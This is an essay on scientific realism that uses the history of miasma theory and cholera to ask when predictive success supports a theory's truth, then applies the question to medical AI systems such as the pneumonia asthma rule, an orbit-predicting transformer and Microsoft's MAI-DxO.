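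Many philosophers read Laudan's list as an inductive argument that because most successful theories of the past were false, today's successful theories are probably false too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that it is unclear how to count theories, and that the induction ignores how much better the evidence for current theories may be. Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, describes Moti Mizrahi's attempt to replace Laudan's chosen examples with random samples. Scientists had abandoned six of the 40 theories and five of the 40 laws sampled. Norton doubts that such simple counting can support a conclusion about all theories, and the same doubt applies to Laudan's list.

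The philosopher Stathis Psillos reads the list differently, as an attempt to break the link between success and truth. On this reading, a few good counterexamples matter more than a long list.

Humoral medicine is not a good counterexample to scientific realism. Juha Saatsi, another realist, argues that success should mean successful prediction, because explanation is too easy. *The Machine Scientists*, an essay on early modern medicine, suggests that humoral medicine may then drop off Laudan's list of successful but false theories. It compares theories that only explain with intelligent design, which can account for any feature of an animal by saying that the designer wanted it. The essay is slightly unfair to Laudan, whose definition of success also mentions predictions and interventions. *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate* (Elliott 2023) describes an older reply, that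 only mature sciences count and humoral medicine came before anything like modern scientific method.

The medical history supports Saatsi's reply. A humoral physician could explain both recoveries and deaths after bleeding, but Pierre Louis's figures did not support the definite claim that prompt bleeding saves people with pneumonia. Most of the theory's apparent successes were patients who would have recovered anyway, so it is weak evidence that a false theory can be successful. Still, physicians were wrong about their own success for two thousand years, which should worry realists too.

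### Which part of a theory deserves the credit

Realists give special weight to prediction because anyone can adjust a theory to fit known facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces this idea to nineteenth-century scientists, including William Whewell, who thought that correctly predicting something new was much stronger evidence than fitting known facts. But a theory can also earn this credit for a fact discovered earlier. Astronomers had already measured an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Albert Einstein published his theory of gravity, but he had not built the theory to fit it. John Worrall therefore requires a use-novel prediction, meaning a correct prediction of a fact not used in building the theory.

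Elliott explains that a good prediction should also be risky. If someone predicts that it will rain in Scotland next year, nobody will be impressed when it does. A correct prediction of exactly how much rain will fall on one village in one afternoon would be far more impressive, because its success would be surprising if the forecaster's theory were false.

Some false theories pass even these tests, and the theory that light travels through an ether is the usual example. Philip Kitcher and Psillos responded with selective realism, the view that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. Realists can then give up the ether and keep the parts that led to the correct predictions.

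*The Machine Scientists* tries this on seventeenth-century physiology. René Descartes thought that a fine fluid flowed from the brain through hollow nerves and swelled the muscles. The Dutch naturalist Jan Swammerdam kept Descartes' idea that the body works like a machine, and inferred that a muscle cut out of an animal should still contract if someone stimulated its nerve. The muscle did contract, though no new fluid could have come from the brain, so the prediction depended on the mechanical idea and not on the fluid. Physiologists later abandoned the fluid, as a selective realist would hope.

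Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, made the rule stricter. He argued that we should believe a claim only if scientists need it to derive the prediction, and only in the weakest form that still gives the result. For example, the claim that some passengers are 50 kilograms too heavy implies the weaker claim that they are too heavy. If the weaker claim is enough to derive the prediction, the prediction's success gives no reason to believe the 50-kilogram figure.

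### Tulodziecki's case for miasma

Tulodziecki (2016) argues in *Against Selective Realism(s)* that the zymotic theory, the chemical version of miasma theory, passes this stricter test even though it was completely wrong. Tulodziecki credits the theory with correct predictions about the air in unhealthy places and about how disease varies with season, weather, crowding and altitude.

The prediction about air is the best of these. If decaying matter in the air causes disease, the air in unhealthy places should contain more of it. The chemist Robert Angus Smith tried to test this. He collected the moisture that condensed in crowded rooms. It smelled of sweat and, when left to stand, turned into a sticky mass full of microscopic organisms. Later he put distilled water in a bottle, let in up to 200 samples of air, shaking the bottle after each one, and measured the organic matter the water had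 picked up.

Smith tested the air in packed railway carriages, in bedrooms before and after someone had slept in them, and in different parts of Manchester. He concluded that a person breathing the air around rotting meat might inhale 9,000 times as much of some organic substance as a person breathing the purest air. The amount varied by a factor of about 22 between parts of the town, and the air over the Atlantic and the Scottish Highlands was clean. The Manchester districts with the most organic matter in their air also had the highest death rates.

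Tulodziecki also cites two of William Farr's laws. One related a district's death rate to its crowding and closely matched the actual rates in 30 London districts. The other was his formula relating cholera to altitude.

According to Tulodziecki, all these predictions depended on three claims:

1. Decaying matter gives off something that causes disease.
2. This substance hangs in the air.
3. It reaches people through the air.

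The first claim is needed to predict more disease near sewage and refuse, and the other two are needed to predict worse air where there is more disease. Tulodziecki argues that nobody could weaken the claims further because they were already so vague. Nobody knew what the substance was, so the theory was only that something from decaying matter travelled through the air and made people ill.

According to Tulodziecki, germ theory kept none of the three. Selective realism would therefore have required its followers in the 1850s to believe, wrongly, in miasmas.

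The case is strong, but some of the predictions are much better than others. The paper lists the seasons both among the well-known facts that the theory explained and among its new predictions. Physicians had known for centuries that many epidemics came in hot weather, and miasma theory had long been used to explain this, so the seasonal pattern is a poor example of a use-novel prediction. The altitude law is a better one, but only its later tests count, because Farr had fitted the formula to the deaths of 1849.

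Smith's measurements were new but probably not risky. Filth gives off vapour whether or not the vapour is harmful, and filthy, crowded districts would have high death rates even if people caught their diseases from water, lice or each other. His results would therefore have been unsurprising even if miasma theory were false. Tulodziecki has shown that a false theory can produce a use-novel prediction, which is a serious problem for realists who require only use-novelty. The case is much weaker against realists who also require the prediction to be risky.

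### Did anything survive?

The most obvious reply realists could make to Tulodziecki's case is that an important part of miasma theory survived, the idea that filth is dangerous. Sanitary reformers kept this idea when they accepted germ theory. Vickers (2017) makes the realist's task easier by arguing that it is enough to show that the false parts of an old theory were not needed for its predictions, without saying which part was true.

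In Smith's case they probably weren't. Suppose that filth causes disease by some unknown route and also makes the air smell foul. The filthiest districts will then have both the worst air and the most deaths, even if nobody falls ill from breathing it. Filth also drains towards low ground, so the same idea predicts more cholera there. Farr's exact formula follows neither from this idea nor from miasma theory. Tulodziecki therefore seems to be wrong that the claims could not be weakened. In a note to a later book, Tulodziecki accepts that, given what is now known, it is not surprising that cholera was more common near contaminated water and places where excrement collected.

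But this reply leaves realists with very little to defend. The claim that filth is dangerous does not refer to an unseen cause, so someone who thinks science can only describe observable patterns could accept it. The claim is also only roughly true. Rotting marsh plants did not cause cholera, and the clear water of the Broad Street pump killed hundreds of people. John Snow's theory, rather than miasma theory, was the accurate version of the idea.

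The true part of a theory is also much easier to pick out afterwards. Kyle Stanford, a critic of realism, objects that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so it is no surprise when the two match. Psillos answers that these are separate questions, and that a historian can work out what produced a theory's success without considering what replaced it. This is possible in principle, but Mario Alai, who defends realism, accepts in *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* that scientists may learn only in hindsight that a claim was not essential. In that case, a successful prediction shows that a theory contains some truth, but not which part is true. Knowing only that much would not have helped a town council in 1852 choose between moving its cesspools and ventilating its houses.

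Another reply is that the altitude law worked only because altitude was a proxy for dirty water, as Snow had argued. This is correct, but it helps Tulodziecki as much as the realists, because it explains how a false theory could make good predictions without a miracle. Bas van Fraassen, another critic of realism, argues that successful theories are simply the ones that survived because they captured real regularities, and Farr's law fits that description well. Norton objects that a theory may survive better if it also captures deeper truths. The history of cholera partly supports Norton, since the altitude law failed in places such as Merthyr Tydfil, while the water theory later explained new outbreaks in East London and Hamburg.

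Realists could also say that miasma theory was never mature enough to count as a counterexample. That reply works for humoral medicine, but it is harder to defend for miasma theory, which drew on Justus von Liebig's chemistry, among the most respected science of its day. It is harder still under Worrall's own test, which counts a theory as mature if it makes use-novel predictions that turn out to be correct. If Smith's measurements count as such a prediction, miasma theory was mature. A realist who still calls it immature needs another definition of maturity, and a good reason for the change besides excluding this example.

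Farr's idea that each disease has its own specific cause, which multiplies inside the patient, is a better candidate for survival. Germ theory kept this idea and made the cause a living thing. Tulodziecki denies that Farr's ferments were early versions of germs, but leaves the argument out of the 2016 paper for lack of space. Even if they were, Tulodziecki adds, this would not help realists, because the predictions about air and altitude did not depend on the ferment.

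That seems right, and it is awkward for selective realism. Farr's idea of a specific, multiplying cause mostly explained facts that doctors already knew, such as why people catch some diseases only once. The claims about decay and foul air produced the predictions, and for cholera those were the claims that scientists abandoned. Someone who followed the selective realist's rule would have kept the wrong half of the theory. (Tulodziecki goes too far in saying that germ theory does not treat air as a medium for disease. Tuberculosis and measles do spread through the air, but from infected people, not from decaying matter.)

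Some realists have tried to save old theories by arguing that their terms referred to real things. According to the causal theory of reference, a scientific term refers to whatever causes the effects that led people to introduce it. Farr knew cholerine, his name for the cholera poison, only by its effects, so on this view the word referred to the cholera bacterium and he was mistaken only about what it was like. That does not make his advice to move uphill any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes another problem with the theory, that almost any term will refer to something as long as the effects have a cause.

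### Why better explanations did not settle it

Tulodziecki argues in a later book that scientists could not have identified the true theory of cholera by choosing the one that explained more, just as they could not have identified it from predictions. Snow could explain why coal miners suffered badly although they worked far from any rotting refuse, and why the workhouse near Broad Street escaped. Believers in miasma could explain why cholera was worse in hot weather, why it appeared in places with no known contact with earlier cases, and why quarantines failed to stop it.

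Snow and the believers in miasma both thought that explaining the facts mattered, but they disagreed about which facts most needed explaining. Many of the believers' questions were about the quality of the air, which hardly interested Snow. Edmund Parkes, one of Snow's ablest critics, thought Snow's explanations were less impressive than Snow claimed, but wrote that proof of Snow's theory would be an immense gain to science. Tulodziecki concludes that experts could not use explanatory power to choose between the theories, because they could not agree on which had more of it.

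Tulodziecki sees value in explanatory power because it can help scientists make progress on the questions they are asking, even when the theory is false. Tulodziecki (2019), in *How (not) to think about theory-change in epidemiology*, adds that realists pay too much attention to the winning side of such disputes and so miss much of what was valuable in them. *Abandoning the Realism Debate* goes further, arguing that there were never two clearly separate theories to compare, since one turned gradually into the other. That is good history, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper, whose argument needs a theory with three definite claims.

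Tulodziecki is right that a reasonable doctor could have taken either side in 1849. But the book also says that the two theories were, for practical purposes, equally compatible with the evidence throughout the 1840s and 1850s, which is too generous to miasma. By 1856 Snow could show that neighbours who breathed the same air died at very different rates depending on their water company. After that, doctors could defend miasma theory only by changing it.

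### Putting numbers on a success

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, shows why the comparison of neighbours mattered more than any number of successful sewers. Let *W* be the theory that people catch cholera from water, *A* the theory that they catch it from air, and *E* the result of some action. Then

$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid A)}$$

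The left side is the odds between the theories after the result. It equals the odds before the result multiplied by how many times as likely the result was on one theory as on the other.

Suppose that the theories start out equally likely, at odds of 1 to 1. A town builds sewers, and both theories give a 0.9 chance that deaths will fall. Another town leaves its sewage where it is and only moves its water intake to a cleaner part of the river. The water theory gives a 0.9 chance that deaths will fall, but the air theory gives only 0.2, since deaths might fall for some other reason. (These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.)

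| Action and result | Chance on the water theory | Chance on the air theory | Odds afterwards, water to air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewers built, deaths fall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| Sewers built, deaths do not fall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 to 1 |
| Intake moved, deaths fall | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Intake moved, deaths do not fall | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 to 8 |

Moving the intake is a useful test of the water theory because, if deaths had not fallen, the odds would have moved to 8 to 1 in favour of the air theory.

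The success of the sewers can favour both the water and air theories over a third theory, even though it does not change the odds between the two. Suppose the third theory is that hunger causes the disease, and it gives only a 0.3 chance of deaths falling after a town builds sewers. If all three theories start out equally likely, success makes the water and air theories each three times as likely as the hunger theory. This supports what the water and air theories have in common, roughly the idea that filth is dangerous.

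Starting odds matter too. A doctor who initially thought the air theory ten times as likely as the water theory would still favour air by about 2.2 to 1 after one successful move of an intake. After a second, independent success, the doctor would favour water by about 2 to 1. Many of Snow's critics had good reasons for their starting opinions, so it was not foolish of them to want more evidence.

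Supporters of the air theory could also protect it by changing it. Farr suggested for a time that foul water gave off poisonous vapour inside people's homes. If moving the intake has a 0.8 chance of success under the amended theory, up from 0.2, its success shifts the odds only to about 1.1 to 1. The amended theory survives the test, but it implies much the same advice about water as Snow's.

The chances of success also depend on what people do. If the water theory is right, sewers that empty below a town's water intake are likely to work, but sewers that empty above it are not. Suppose sewers that empty above the intake have a 0.2 chance of success on the water theory and still have a 0.9 chance on the air theory. A failure then moves the odds to 8 to 1 in favour of water. London's sewers commission set up something like this test in the late 1840s when it flushed the sewers into the Thames.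 Farr's figures showed that cholera then killed far more people in districts that drank from the river in central London than in districts supplied from further upstream. But many of the badly supplied districts also lay on low ground, so the air theory could explain the difference too.

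## When advice from an AI system works, 2015 to 2026

Doctors now get advice from machine-learning systems, which find patterns in large numbers of examples. Nobody writes down the theory behind such a system, so its users can often judge it only by its results. But researchers can also test it on a second task to see whether what made it succeed at the first still helps.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural nets, whose many adjustable numbers nobody can read as rules. In one set of records, a neural net was given pairs of patients, one who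 had died and one who had survived, and it assigned the higher risk to the one who had died in 86% of pairs. Logistic regression, the simpler method that Bingham and colleagues later applied to Farr's districts, did so in 77%.

Another method in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their death rate below that of other patients. Without hospital treatment, they would have been in much greater danger.

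The model predicted how patients would do with their usual care, but the hospitals needed to know how those patients would do at home. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they go to intensive care and 25% die if they stay at home. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict a 5% death rate. If the hospital therefore sent 200 asthmatics home, 50 would die instead of 10.

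Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those asthmatics had gone to intensive care too. Caruana (2022) points out that learning patterns like this one raises a model's score on such a test. The researchers noticed the problem only because they could read the rule. They assumed that the neural nets had learned it as well, and decided not to use them on patients. They knew how to correct the nets for asthma but could not tell what else needed correcting. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing the coefficient.

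They were probably right to be cautious. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up a separate score for each fact about a patient, and for some pairs of facts, so a doctor can inspect each score on a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s neural net had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the readable rules did not include it.

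### Predictions that come true

If a hospital had sent its asthmatics home, the extra deaths would at least have contradicted the prediction. But a harmful prediction can also come true because doctors act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines this danger.

Suppose a hospital gives every patient a demanding treatment. A model correctly predicts that frail patients are more likely to die, so the doctors spare them the treatment, which had been helping them.

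| | Frail patients who die | Other patients who die | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 |
| Frail patients no longer treated | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 |

The model has led to 40 more deaths, but it now looks better at predicting who will die. On the measure used for the pneumonia models, counting ties as half, its score rises from 62% to 80%. If the hospital also checked the predicted percentages, it would see that twice as many frail patients had died as the model predicted. Even then, the doctors might conclude that these patients had been more hopeless than anyone thought. To discover the harm, they would need to compare frail patients who got the treatment with similar ones who did not, but they no longer give it to any frail patients. Pierre Louis had the opposite problem, because all his patients were bled and he had no untreated ones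 for comparison.

### Orbits without gravity

In both medical examples the predictions were accurate but the advice was bad. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a more basic question, whether a model that predicts well has learned the laws behind what it predicts. They chose the orbits of planets because the laws are known. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

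$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of neural net behind today's chatbots, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. For solar systems it had not been trained on, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

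They then trained the model a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. For our own solar system they gave it the true force at 1% of the points. A model that already worked with masses and distances should have needed only a few examples, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. They repeated the search on five different samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

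$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which makes the force depend on one of the masses and nothing else. Three of the five formulas left out distance altogether. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the method could detect the law in a model that used it.

The program will find some formula even for muddled answers, so the strange formulas are better evidence that the model lacked Newton's law than that it contained five other laws. But a broader test gave a similar result. Across 100 small artificial tasks, the model often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

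This was a fairly small model trained only on coordinates, so the result does not show what the large language models of 2026 understand about physics. The failure is also not inevitable, because Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which another kind of neural net did recover the law of gravity after researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) tries to explain why the transformer failed, which was still unclear.

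The researchers trained models on millions of games of the board game Othello until nearly all the moves the models predicted were legal, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real board. This suggests that the models had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, which was all that their first training had rewarded. Models that relied more on the true board also did better at new tasks, such as telling which player had more pieces.

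Vafa and colleagues compare their model with Kepler. Though they don't make the comparison, it also resembles William Farr's formula in one respect. The formula predicted which districts would have the most cholera deaths but did not identify what people had to change to prevent them. Farr, however, published the theory behind his formula, so John Snow could dispute it. A transformer comes with no stated theory, so researchers have to study its behavior to infer what it has learned.

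### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. Existing medical AI typically examines all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO instead asks questions, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its possible diagnoses as it goes. One language model plays five roles, according to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). One role ranks the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses up to three tests at a time. The other three look for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, watch the costs, and check the reasoning for contradictions.

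The researchers used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records. One AI system supplied information from the records on request and another graded the final diagnosis, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the journal cases and 80% of the emergency cases. Generalist physicians were right in 47% of the emergency cases. They were right in 36% of the journal cases with reference works and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

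These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. They show that the system can collect evidence from a written record and name the disease much more often than a generalist working alone. Specialists and teams of doctors, who would normally handle such difficult cases, did not take part.

The scores are less informative about how the system reasons, because a system that reached the same diagnoses in another way would have scored the same. They do not show, for example, whether the discussion between the five roles produced the diagnosis. A better test is to run the same language model without the roles. Sizov (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the five-role system improved the results further.

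In one of the study's examples, a patient with scurvy kept falling, had weak legs, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and teeth that fell out. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

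The system may have understood scurvy, but it would have ordered the same test if it had only learned that reports of scurvy often mention both bleeding gums and a lack of fruit. Researchers could find out which by changing the record so that the patient drank fruit juice every day, but only juice prepared and stored like James Lind's rob. The system would still order the test if it took account of how the juice was made, but probably not if it relied on the absence of fruit.

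The study also did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. ICT&health notes that success in a simulation may not carry over to everyday care, so this will be a harder test. To find out whether the system improves health, researchers would also have to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors do not.

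### Checking advice that nobody can follow

A doctor who cannot follow a system's reasoning can still check whether its past advice turned out well, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and whether other systems agree. These checks can expose an unreliable system, but a system can pass them all and still be wrong about causes. The asthma rule fitted the patients in the records, and three different methods agreed on it because all three had learned from patients whose asthma had led doctors to give them extra care.

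Agreement among advisers is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. If five advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they always err together, they are unanimous every time and wrong 20% of the time. The five roles in MAI-DxO all use one language model, so an error in that model's knowledge of a disease could affect all five. The role assigned to look for contrary evidence may catch a hasty conclusion, but it is less likely to catch an error it shares with the others.

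A better check is to change the conditions so that a sound model and a suspected shortcut would give different answers. This is why, in the Bayesian calculation, moving a water intake was a better test than building sewers. Vafa and colleagues did this by testing predictions of forces instead of positions. For asthma, researchers could look for hospitals that did not routinely send asthmatics to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical, so a natural experiment of this kind may be the best test available. The cleaning of Havana was an accidental test of this kind for the filth theory of yellow fever.

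These tests can check only for shortcuts that someone already suspects, and nobody in the 1990s suspected the one about chest pain. Passing a test also gives little assurance that a system will work when conditions differ in ways the test didn't cover.

### While conditions stay the same

Some users may reasonably say they need only reliable results. Caruana argues that whether a model is correct depends on its use. In his view, the pneumonia model, including its asthma rule, is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they usually get, and the model predicts that well. Farr's altitude law would have been useful to a life insurer in 1854 for much the same reason.

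The reply is right as long as conditions stay the same, but a user who does not know why a model works may not know which conditions matter. The insurer would start getting wrong predictions from the model if hospitals stopped sending asthmatics to intensive care, even if the patients were just like those in the old records. A hospital has a further difficulty because it uses the predictions to decide who gets which care. Once it sends patients home on the model's advice, it has changed the conditions that made the predictions accurate.
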